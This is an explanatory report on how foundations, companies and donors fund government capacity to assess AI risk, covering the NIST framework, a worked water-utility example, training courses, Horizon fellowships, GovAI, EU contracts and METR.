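# Philanthropic Funding of Government Capacity for AI Risk Assessment

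## AI risk assessment and the organisations that lack staff for it

Philanthropic funding of government capacity for AI risk assessment is the use of private money to help public bodies judge the dangers of artificial intelligence. Capacity means the staff, skills, time, information and authority an organisation needs to do a task. The donors are foundations, company charities, AI companies and individuals. They pay for training for officials, placements (full-time government posts whose salaries an outside organisation covers) and risk analysis that specialists supply free or below cost. The help goes to government departments, regulators and small operators of water, power and hospital services.

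The need arises because AI is entering essential services quickly. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can safeguard it. They see a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They write that a faulty control system at a water utility could cut off the water supply, whereas a faulty model at a bank might send someone a needless fraud alert.

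An AI risk assessment identifies what harm an AI system could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and what would reduce it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A fault that wastes a few dollars of chemicals every week can therefore be a smaller risk than one that makes a town ill once in twenty years.

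### The four functions of the NIST framework

The best-known American method is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that the agency is now revising. Its chapter *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

The Govern function covers the organisation itself. Its leaders decide how much risk to tolerate, name the people who are responsible for AI, train them, keep an inventory of the AI systems in use and plan for the failure of a supplier's product. This work is also part of the other three functions.

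In Map, staff establish the context by recording the system's purpose, its intended users, the limits of its knowledge, the consequences of its errors and how people will oversee it. They then estimate the likelihood and size of each possible impact. They should then know enough to make a first go/no-go decision.

If an organisation decides to go ahead with an AI system, it gathers evidence about the risks under the "measure" function of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST calls for tests before deployment and regularly afterwards, in conditions close to real use, and the tests should involve people who did not build the system. They should show that the system can "fail safely". The organisation also records any risks that cannot be measured.

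Under Manage, the organisation acts on what it has found. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. It also compares the AI system with alternatives that use no AI, makes someone responsible for switching the system off if it does not work as intended, and monitors the system once it is running.

These functions have 72 subcategories. NIST says that they are not a checklist and that organisations may choose among them according to their resources. This flexibility is of limited help to a small organisation, because picking the dozen that matter for a given system takes some of the expertise it lacks.

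NIST has begun to narrow the choice for essential services. In April 2026 Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a two-page concept note, announced a "profile", meaning a version of the framework fitted to one field, for critical infrastructure. It is to point operators towards specific practices and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers. Sheh and Stanley want it to reflect old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, and to offer steps for people at any level of AI expertise. They also stress predictable behaviour and systems that fall back to a safe state when something breaks. (Readers who look for this work on the agency's website will meet an unfamiliar term: since an executive order of September 2026, NIST has been replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" in its communications.)

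WaterISAC's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Offer Practical Starting Points for Water Utilities* (2026), a note from the water sector's security information centre, describes the general framework as perhaps the most accessible first step for utilities. It suggests beginning with an inventory of AI already in use, including features that vendors have built into other products. How utilities should then put the framework into practice is less settled. In March 2026 the Water Research Foundation's *RFP 5394* (2026) invited researchers to work out, among other things, how utilities could adopt and apply the framework's four functions.

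### A dosing tool at a three-person utility

A hypothetical utility that treats river water has three employees: a manager, a certified operator and a clerk. The operator adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and settle out, and sets the dose based on the condition of the incoming water. A vendor offers software that reads the sensors and adjusts the dose automatically, and promises a smaller chemical bill.

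Such an offer is plausible. In *Machine Learning (ML) Applications in Water Treatment*, Chowdhury (2025) counted at least 91 peer-reviewed studies of AI in water treatment since 1997, 41 of them on coagulation and the clumping that follows it. *Development and Deployment of Data-Driven Optimization Models in Full-Scale Wastewater Treatment Plants*, a conference paper, describes a commercial system from the engineering firm Jacobs that produces automated dosing strategies at eight plants.

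Under the govern function, the utility has to decide who is responsible for the tool and settle the terms on which it is supplied. The fullest list of terms is in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued with partners in five other countries in December 2025. Under this guidance, operators should find out where the model runs, whether it works without a constant internet connection and what the vendor may do with the plant's data. They should also keep the ability to switch AI features off, and the vendor should tell them if it learns that the product can give bad advice. Someone has to write these terms into a contract, and none of the utility's three employees is a lawyer.

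Mapping starts with whether the product advises or acts. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* describes tools whose suggested doses an operator can accept or decline. This vendor's product changes the dose itself, and CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice. They advise limiting active control by AI unless a human is in the loop. The utility would then list what could go wrong. A dirty sensor might wrongly report clear water, a storm might bring water unlike anything in the training data, or an intruder might come in through the vendor's connection. Too much coagulant wastes money, and too little can let particles and microbes through the filters. The operator knows the river and the plant better than any consultant and can do much of this work, but probably does not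 know how machine-learning models fail or how to secure a new link between the pumps and an outside company's cloud.

Measuring the risk is harder. The engineering firm Carollo tested fourteen machine-learning models on more than 3,000 samples collected over three years at a Texas plant, and found that accuracy depended on how closely new water resembled the water in the record. The utility would therefore need to know which conditions the vendor's data covered, and whether they included its own spring floods. It could also run the tool for 90 days without letting it control the pumps, and compare its doses with the operator's. Even if the trial produced no serious errors, and every day carried the same independent chance of one, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a serious error on about 3% of days, or twelve days a year. Conditions also vary, so a trial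 over 90 dry summer days would give almost no information about how the tool would perform in a flood.

False alarms raise a similar problem. Suppose the tool has a fault detector that catches both of the real faults that occur each year, but also goes off on 5% of the days without a fault. It will produce about eighteen false alarms a year and two true ones. An operator who finds that nine alarms in ten are false will soon start ignoring them. The calculation takes only elementary statistics, but someone has to know that it is needed and ask the vendor for the error rates.

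Managing the risk might mean buying the tool only to recommend changes, having the operator approve each one, setting a hard limit on the dose and adding a second sensor as a check. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, watch for drift (the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data) and keep up the manual skills they will need when the system is down. A city might assign each of these duties to a different team, but here the operator has to do them all as well as fix burst mains.

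### Three kinds of user, and how short of staff they are

Regulators, agencies that buy AI and infrastructure operators all need assessments, but they need different things from them.

A regulator assessing AI systems that others build or run needs staff who can recognise a weak test submitted by a company, and the authority to demand evidence. For industrial machinery, it may also lack a suitable standard because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. The number of rules it may have to enforce is growing. *A Grant Program to Enhance State and Local Government AI Capacity*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that legislatures in 45 US states introduced more than 550 bills on AI regulation that year, while public agencies often lacked the people and skills to carry out such rules.

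An agency that buys AI has most of its power over the vendor before it signs the contract. It can write tests into the tender, refuse a product that fails them and insist on an exit clause, provided somebody on the staff knows what to ask for. In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists cites a 2024 survey in which six in ten public sector professionals named the AI skills gap as their biggest obstacle to using AI tools. It also counts more than 450,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs nationwide and argues that lower salaries make the shortage worse in government. Both numbers are rough guides, because the survey is two years old and recorded opinions about using AI, not vacancies for people who can assess it, and the job count covers the whole economy. The memo was also written to persuade Congress to spend $55 million on the problem.

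Operators have to live with an AI system after everyone else has approved it. Better figures are available for water utilities. The United States has nearly 50,000 community water systems, and more than 91% of them serve 10,000 people or fewer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Water Systems*. *Testimony of Eric Hill* (2026) describes the staffing at one utility, in Russellville, Alabama. Hill, its manager, told a House subcommittee in February that its 26 employees run a drinking water plant and a wastewater plant with no in-house engineers, no lawyer and no compliance officer. He added that up to half of the country's water workforce may leave within ten years. Hill was speaking for the National Rural Water Association, which receives federal money to help small utilities and was asking for more, but the Russellville staffing is a matter of fact. Russellville is also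 large compared with a utility that has three employees.

The American Water Works Association's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) summarises its annual survey, which covered 2,171 people in September and October 2025. In the survey, 49% said they had no policy governing the use of AI, and only 43% of utilities were largely or fully able to cover their costs from rates and fees. Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report* indicates that most respondents came from larger systems, so small systems are probably worse off.

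These figures show a general staff shortage and do not measure how many people can assess an AI system. It is fairly safe to infer a shortage of those people too, because a utility with no engineer is unlikely to employ anyone who can test a machine-learning model.

### From a donor's money to a change in harm

Training, placements and analysis relieve the shortage in different ways. Training raises the skills of people already in post, a placement adds a person, and subsidised analysis delivers the finished work to an organisation that could not have done it. To judge whether any of them works, evaluators lay out a results chain, the series of steps by which money is supposed to end in less harm. Here is one for an invented programme that offers free assessments to small utilities:

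| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| Money | A foundation grants $400,000 |
| Activity | Engineers visit 40 utilities that are considering a dosing tool |
| Output | 40 completed assessments |
| Change in knowledge | 30 managers can explain when the tool is likely to fail |
| Change in decision | 16 utilities insist on manual approval of each dose, or refuse the tool |
| Change in harm | Fewer dosing failures in later years |

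An output is what the programme delivers, here the 40 assessments. An outcome is what changes as a result, such as a decision, a rule or a safer system. Outputs are easy to count and programmes tend to report them, but any step between an output and an outcome can fail. For example, a manager may read and understand the assessment but still buy the tool because the budget is short.

To measure the programme's effect, an evaluator also needs to estimate how many of the 16 cautious decisions would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Suppose that 10 of 40 similar utilities that received no assessment also insisted on manual approval or refused the tool, because a state agency had sent every utility a warning. The programme would then account for about 6 of the 16 decisions.

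Additionality is the part of a result that would not have occurred without the donor's money. It can be smaller again. If the state had been ready to pay for 20 of the 40 assessments, half of that effect would have come about anyway, and the donor can claim 3 decisions. The cost per cautious decision was $25,000 at first sight. It is about $67,000 against the counterfactual and $133,000 once additionality comes in. (The last figure is too harsh if the state spent the money it saved on something equally useful.)

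Donors care most about the final link, from safer decisions to less harm, but evaluators can seldom observe it. If each of the 40 utilities would otherwise have a serious dosing failure once in fifty years, the group would average fewer than one a year, and evaluators would need decades of records to show that a programme had halved even that rate. They therefore usually assess only the decisions and argue that safer ones mean less harm.

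## How donors pay to train officials and place experts in government

Donors who want officials to make better decisions about AI mostly fund short courses or salaries. An online course can reach hundreds of thousands of people for a few dollars each, while a year's salary places one expert in one office. The money usually goes through a non-profit or training company that recruits people, teaches them and reports the results. The donor's choice of intermediary largely determines which risks the officials learn about.

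### How Coefficient Giving chooses

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, shows how one large donor decides what to fund. Coefficient Giving is an American grantmaker that called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. With an applicant's permission, Coefficient Giving also shares proposals with more than 20 other philanthropists concerned about AI risks.

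Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, a form expected to take about an hour, and staff aimed to reply within three weeks. Those who passed usually wrote a full proposal, which was expected to take another two to six hours, and then discussed the plan and budget with a grant investigator.

Training projects were eligible for Coefficient Giving's funding if they prepared talented people for jobs in AI governance, or helped people already in government and industry understand what advanced AI might do and how to limit the harm. Fellowships, mentoring, workshops and courses all qualified. A training proposal needed either a solid record of relevant work or a compelling argument that it would reduce catastrophic risk, whereas a research project had to meet many conditions from a longer list.

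The funder's staff first judged every applicant on its theory of change, a written account, prepared in advance, of how its work would lead to the intended results. A non-profit that wanted $500,000 a year to train staff at an AI regulator, for example, would have to argue that trained staff would recognise a weak safety test, that the regulator would then demand a better one, and that the developer would then fix or hold back a dangerous model. The funder's staff also considered the applicant's record and strategic judgement at this stage, and left a closer look at cost, scale and possible harmful side effects for the full proposal. This review tests whether the theory is plausible, but evidence that it holds can come only later, when the organisation asks for more money.

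Coefficient Giving prefers to start with grants that are small by its own standards. A first grant is typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and a renewal may be larger if the project has gone well. Coefficient Giving suggests that projects costing less than $200,000 a year ideally look for another funder, so a course for one county's purchasing staff would probably be too small.

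The call also covered only work likely to have a major bearing on global catastrophic risks from "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker gave deliberate misuse of advanced AI and loss of control over autonomous systems as two examples of how a catastrophe might happen. The invented programme of free assessments for 40 water utilities would almost certainly not qualify, however well it worked, because losing one town's water supply would not be a global catastrophe.

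Other donors focus on different harms. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations which in October 2025 announced $500 million in funding over five years, is concerned with AI's effects on work, education, democracy, culture and security. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation mainly helps non-profits and public institutions use AI for public benefit. Either could more easily justify helping a small utility, though training risk assessors is not the main purpose of either. The groups of donors overlap slightly. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has also funded the placement programme that Open Philanthropy started.

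Since January, Coefficient Giving has spent more staff time finding gaps itself and less on open applications. It expects its total giving on AI governance to grow during 2026. It will probably open more calls for applications but has not decided when, and until then training organisations depend more on its staff noticing them.

### Short courses for very large numbers of officials

The Government AI Campus is the largest of the donor-funded courses described here. Apolitical, an online learning network for public servants, opened it in 2023 and taught 13,000 people in a pilot paid for by the Rockefeller Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. In June 2024 Google.org added $5 million (Tech.eu, *Apolitical granted $5M from Google.org for government AI training*, 2024), with the aim of reaching one million government workers within two years.

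Google.org gives the company a grant, which it uses to write five new courses, translate its material into ten languages, brief senior officials, and adapt the content to particular countries with help from their ministries. Officials then take the courses for free, either because they found them on their own or because their government told them to. Afterwards, the company asks them for feedback.

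By 19 May 2026 Apolitical had counted 500,000 trained public servants in 163 countries. Its original goal was to train one million in two years, a period that ended at about that time, and it now hopes to reach that number by the end of 2026. Nearly 200,000 learners completed the main introductory course in Rwanda, and another 100,000 took it through the Indian government's training platform. Those two countries account for about three-fifths of the total, and the other 161 average some 1,200 learners each.

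It is also unclear how much training the "trained" officials received. Apolitical's *The Government AI Campus in Action* (2025) put the total at 100,000 public servants in July 2025, but a footnote suggests that this included everyone who opened the campus's tools or content. The company did not define "trained" when it announced the half-million figure. Completed courses, such as Rwanda's, are better evidence of training than visits.

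Rwanda is the clearest example here of donor-funded AI training for the government of a poorer country. Two ministries made the course, *Understand How AI Impacts You and Your Government*, compulsory for the whole public service. According to Apolitical, at least 76% of those who have finished it are frontline workers. They may well encounter AI tools at work, but few of them will decide whether the state should buy them. It is also uncertain how much difference Google's funding made. It helped to produce and translate the material, but public servants took the course because the Rwandan government required it, and the ministries might have required a different free course if this one had not existed.

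Officials who learn about AI risk seem to learn mostly how to use AI safely themselves. In its 2025 report, Apolitical warns that staff who use AI without guidance are more likely to use it unsafely or badly. Of the registrations it lists for six online events, nearly four in five were for sessions on using AI tools, working faster or writing prompts. The most popular session drew 2,757 registrations, while one on how countries regulate AI drew 845. Learning to check a chatbot's answers makes an official a safer user of AI, but it doesn't prepare them to judge a vendor's test results for a dosing tool.

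In an interview with Google, the company's chief executive, Robyn Scott, cited a survey of more than 4,000 public servants in which only 35% of those rolling out AI in government were familiar with safety frameworks. Scott called the number "very scary". Officials who are rolling out AI are a far smaller group than officials in general, and a more natural audience for training in risk assessment.

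Apolitical relies on learners' own reports to measure results. Three-quarters report more confidence in using AI, 84% agree that the campus made them more effective at work, and 87% found the training relevant. The last two figures rest on a little over 10,000 responses, about 2% of the half million people the company counts as trained, and those who responded probably liked the course more than those who did not. On the results chain, the number of people trained is an output, and the survey is weak evidence of a change in knowledge. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of training in risk assessment, because a good lesson might leave an official less confident in a vendor's product.

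The need has grown faster than the teaching. In polls of its own community, Apolitical found that 59% used generative AI at work in 2024 and 15% had received training. A year later the figures were 82% and 25%, so the gap had widened from 44 percentage points to 57. (The samples were small, about 590 and 300 people, and came from officials interested enough to join.)

Google.org has also funded courses in the United States. *Google.org announces $15 million in AI training grants for the government workforce* (Dahut, 2024) describes two grants. One gave $5 million to InnovateUS, which offers free courses to state and local staff and planned to reach more than 100,000 of them. That is about $50 per intended learner, ten times the figure for Apolitical, though the plan included workshops and coaching as well as online material.

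The other grant gave $10 million to the Partnership for Public Service, a non-partisan non-profit, for a new Center for Federal AI. The centre was to run internships and a free AI leadership programme for federal officials. This approach differs from Apolitical's. Since 2019 the Partnership had trained 550 of the most senior career officials, from more than 50 agencies, who together oversaw hundreds of thousands of staff. Officials at that level can refuse a system or order another test, so what they learn can affect decisions more directly. But the figure of 550 only counts the officials trained, and Dahut reports nothing about what they did differently.

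InnovateUS, which has now trained 250,000 people, up from 40,000 at the time of the grant, has been more candid about this. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* calls the findings on confidence after training encouraging, but says the bigger question is whether the learning affects everyday work and improves services for residents. That question does not cover whether graduates become better at spotting a dangerous system.

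Google.org funds all these courses, and its parent company sells AI to governments. Karen Dahut, who announced the American grants, is the chief executive of Google Public Sector, which makes those sales. The courses lean towards AI adoption, as does Google.org's other giving in the field. In February, Google (2026) announced a $30 million challenge for projects that use AI to improve public services, six times the size of the Apolitical grant.

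### Placements: the Horizon Fellowship

Apolitical teaches officials about AI, while the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, teaches people who already understand AI about government. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, explained why in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). While recruiting for a Georgetown University think tank, he met many people with excellent technical knowledge but no policy experience. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, which he thought was a loss for government.

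Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for applications to its 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews, supply references and complete a short paid piece of work. They must know AI, biotechnology or another emerging technology, but need no background in policy. Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November 2026.

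From January to March the new fellows train part-time and online, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they look for a host. Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and holds practice interviews, but the fellow chooses where to apply and the host decides whom to take. Most fellows get several offers.

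Fellows usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays their salary and benefits, and the host office directs their work. A term lasts twelve months, and a second is possible. The host office gains a specialist without needing a vacancy or a salary budget of its own, though federal law limits outside pay.

In 2026 Horizon added a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship. Ogar (2026) describes its terms in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. The fellowship is for people who can be useful from the first day, including former officials, and places them only in executive branch offices to work on AI security. Horizon prefers candidates who hold or have held a security clearance, since some offices require one and fellows who already have one can start sooner. Applications closed on 22 July, and placements were to begin as soon as possible.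 Placements last one year, according to fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026).

| Post | Typical experience | Salary | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow (six months) | Under 3 years | $78,000 | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 and up | Federal agencies, Congress, think tanks |
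| Rapid Response fellow | 2 to 6 years or more | $170,000 to $200,000 and up | Executive branch |
| Rapid Response senior fellow | 10 to 15 years or more | $250,000 and up | Executive branch |

In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would not work for a government salary afterwards. The Rapid Response salaries are in tension with that aim. Pay for most career federal staff is capped a little below $200,000, so a senior fellow on $250,000 would have to take a large pay cut to stay in government. This matters less if the purpose is to get a year of expert help quickly.

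### Who pays for Horizon

Horizon began as a trial inside Open Philanthropy, which gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class and then made further grants to launch it as an independent organisation. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from American tax filings, lists a 2023 grant of $11.8 million from Good Ventures, which Horizon could spend as it saw fit. This resembles the approach in the 2026 call, where a donor tries a project first and gives more once it seems to work, but the sums are several times larger than usual.

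The filings list $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from eleven funders between 2022 and 2024. Nearly three-fifths of that came through four organisations that manage donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes. The largest of the four were National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The filings list the organisations but not the account holders, so outsiders cannot use them to work out how much of Horizon's money originally came from any one donor.

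Horizon accepts no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs. Its policy is also to refuse donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and lets fellows and hosts set their own agenda. These assurances have not satisfied critics of Open Philanthropy's focus on long-term AI risks.

Horizon passes some of the money on to other organizations. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The Federation, whose memo asked Congress to pay for AI skills in state and local government, therefore has some stake in the subject. It also has its own AI policy fellows.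 Its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces a cohort whose projects include better ways to evaluate advanced models for government use.

### What Horizon reports

Horizon says that it finds a host for nearly 100% of its fellows, and that over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Its network has more than 100 fellows and alumni. These are good numbers for a programme of this kind, but they are not quite a measure of government capacity. The matching rate counts think tanks as well as agencies and Congress, so it does not show how many government offices gained a fellow. Fellows also do not necessarily work on AI risk assessment. Early fellows studied biotechnology research in Russia and technology infrastructure in Africa, and one helped to run a federal programme of free Covid tests and masks.

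A filled post is an output on the results chain. An alumnus who stays in government adds to its capacity for longer, but this still comes before any change in a decision. Zwetsloot made the same point in 2023, describing most of the expected benefits as "more nebulous and long-term", namely having enough people in government who could answer policymakers' questions about new technology.

The retention figure also doesn't show how many fellows would have worked in policy without Horizon. People who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy, and Horizon picks the best of them, so many would have found policy jobs on their own. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, addressed this question in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* by interviewing fellows when Horizon had placed a little over 50. All those interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision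 to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, but Horizon had trained and paid these fellows, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

The cost of each additional policy career depends on how many fellows would have entered policy anyway. In a hypothetical program, 100 fellows each serve for a year at a cost of $150,000 per fellow, and 90 stay in policy. If none of those 90 would otherwise have worked in policy, donors have paid about $167,000 for each additional career. If 60 would have done so anyway, the figure is $500,000. In both cases, the host offices also get a year of work from each fellow, which may be worth the money by itself.

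### OpenAI's grant to oversight bodies

OpenAI's post *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (18 August 2026) announces $5 million in training, technical support and OpenAI credits (prepaid use of the company's models) for public bodies that check how governments use AI for national security. The other programmes do not single out these bodies. OpenAI argues that small teams with paper-era methods cannot review systems that work at machine speed, and so need AI themselves.

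Over the following year, OpenAI plans to look for places where AI or technical support could help the reviewers, supply the training and credits, and test tools for examining the records behind an AI-assisted decision. A reviewer could use these tools to see what information went into the system, what came out and which other tools the system used. Examining these records is closer to risk assessment than taking a general course on AI, because it concerns particular systems and decisions.

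OpenAI's $5 million would pay for about 33 years of a Horizon fellow's time, but the two are not really comparable, because OpenAI does not say how much of its total will be credits. Credits usually cost a company less than their face value, and they bring new users to its product. The reviewers may have to judge agencies that run OpenAI's models, so it matters who controls the results. OpenAI promises that participating bodies will keep control of their evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible".

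OpenAI intends to judge the initiative by whether reviewers get better at meeting their obligations and whether the public has stronger reasons to trust government AI. Both are outcomes, a later stage of results than anything Apolitical or Horizon reports. But the post includes no way to measure either one, and the programme is too new to have results.

### Five dollars or $150,000

The Apolitical grant works out to $5 for each of the million people it was meant to reach, or $10 for each of the half million counted by May 2026. Both figures leave out the Rockefeller money and Google.org's earlier support, so the true cost to donors is somewhat higher.

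Each Horizon fellow costs about $150,000 a year in direct payments: $130,000 in salary, $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development. Fellows who have to move to Washington can receive up to $3,000 more. The total a year earlier, for the 2026 cohort, was about $131,000, based on the pay listed in Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. Neither figure includes Horizon's spending on its own staff, recruitment and training. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year of independence, not all of it on fellows' pay.

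At these prices, one fellow-year costs the donor as much as 30,000 places on the course. This comparison slightly favors the course because it leaves out the cost of the learners' time, which the government pays. If the course takes two hours and an official's time costs the government $10 an hour, the government spends $20 on each learner and the donor spends $5. The donor pays nearly all the cost of a placement, and the government provides a desk and some supervision.

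Whether the course or the fellow is the better buy depends on how many decisions each one changes. Suppose one learner in 10,000 later stops or improves a bad purchase of an AI system. Then training 30,000 learners, which costs about as much as one fellow for a year, produces three better decisions, and the fellow has to match that within the year. If the rate is one in 100,000, the course produces about one better decision for the price of three fellow-years, and a reasonably useful fellow is clearly the better buy. Completion counts and confidence surveys don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

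The choice between funding short courses and funding placements depends partly on the work officials need to do. A few hours of good teaching could be enough to get an official to ask a vendor how often its fault detector raises false alarms, but deciding whether a developer's safety test was sound takes someone with years of technical experience and the time to read the evidence. For a regulator or a national security office, a placement is therefore likely to be more useful than any number of short courses, provided that the fellow really works on AI risk and officials listen to the fellow's advice.

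The expertise that fellows bring is also temporary, since it leaves with them after a year or two unless the office has found money for a permanent job. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are too small to meet the need and are not a long-term solution on their own, because government needs this capacity permanently and on its own staff.

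## Research institutes that analyse AI risk for governments on grants

A government that cannot hire enough experts can still use the work of experts elsewhere. Several non-profit institutes study AI risk with donors' money and give officials the results for free. A donor has usually paid for the work before any official asks a question.

### From a grant to an official's desk

GovAI, a ten-year-old institute in London, spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024. Only part of this paid for AI risk assessment, because it also covered fellowships and research on other subjects, such as the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as the institute's main donors.

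GovAI chooses its own research questions. It works on a few broad themes, and its researchers' priorities can change substantially during a year. Donors probably influence the choice of questions mainly by deciding which institutes to fund.

One of its reports, by Luca Righetti, estimates how much AI could raise the risk of a biological attack. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but officials cannot tell from a test score how likely an attack is. Righetti built a simple model from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. Righetti estimated that if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 more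 expected deaths a year. (Dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-point increase gives about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind.) Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar central estimates, but all of them were very uncertain.

An official could compare the 12,000 deaths with the cost of a safeguard, or keep the method but replace Righetti's assumptions with classified intelligence about likely attackers. An institute that works from published sources cannot use that intelligence.

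Institutes get their analysis to officials in several ways. GovAI publishes reports and holds seminars and closed discussions. Its staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the EU's AI Act to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Other institutes send memos to a single office, answer public consultations, testify to legislators or supply draft text. An official who receives a long report has to find the pages relevant to a rule and turn them into legal language, while good draft text can go almost straight into the rule.

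### What a government contract changes

Under a contract, the agency chooses the question, pays for the answer and selects the supplier under procurement rules. In 2025, the European Commission sought contractors to support its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the same amount for loss of control over AI. It argues that AI safety groups overlook such contracts.

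The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires the suppliers to hold workshops with the AI Office, write risk scenarios and thresholds, build tests that stay private to the Commission, and brief officials regularly on new models and incidents. FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), says the work will last three years and that GovAI is a subcontractor.

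The contract makes the work more relevant because it requires FAR.AI's group to help the Commission set the threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The Commission needs that threshold because it can require a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model. A grant-funded institute might publish an excellent paper on thresholds that answers a slightly different question, or publish it after officials have decided.

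Grants are usually faster than tenders, since an institute that already has funding can start work the day a question comes up. Bids for the Commission's tender were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) dates the awards to late 2025, and FAR.AI announced its award in February 2026.

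A government can award a contract faster without competition, but it then cannot compare rival offers. *International Resource* (2025), a notice of 23 April from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, explains why the department needed an outside organisation to recruit and pay the experts writing the International AI Safety Report. The department published the £720,000 award 26 days later. By contrast, 18 suppliers bid for the contract in Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* to help Britain's AI Security Institute test advanced models.

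Grants also give an institute more independence from the agency. It can study a problem that officials would rather avoid and publish an answer they dislike, whereas a contractor hoping for more work has a reason to be tactful. In October 2025 the British government signed a contract worth about £64,000 for a review of the AI Security Institute's own risk assessment methods. It held no competition and received one tender, according to the official procurement site Find a Tender. The reviewer may have been frank, but was chosen and paid by the government. A grant-funded institute depends on its donors instead, and critics object to that dependence too.

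Contractors have better access to information than grant-funded institutes, because an agency can share confidential material with a supplier under terms that bind both sides. The AI Office also has legal powers that no institute has. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that from August 2026 companies would have to answer the office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. It also reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, which helps to explain why the office buys outside help.

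The contracts are small compared with the grants. If all six lots run for three years, the Commission is spending about €3 million a year on them, while GovAI alone spent $11.9 million in 2025. Donors therefore probably subsidise the contracts indirectly, by paying to train and keep some of the experts the Commission then hires for particular tasks. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that won the lot on sociotechnical risks, is an exception.

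### METR and the companies it assesses

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Foundations and individuals provide most of its money. METR takes no funding from AI companies, although they let it use their models free of charge. Its donors also include a government body, the AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on loss of control.

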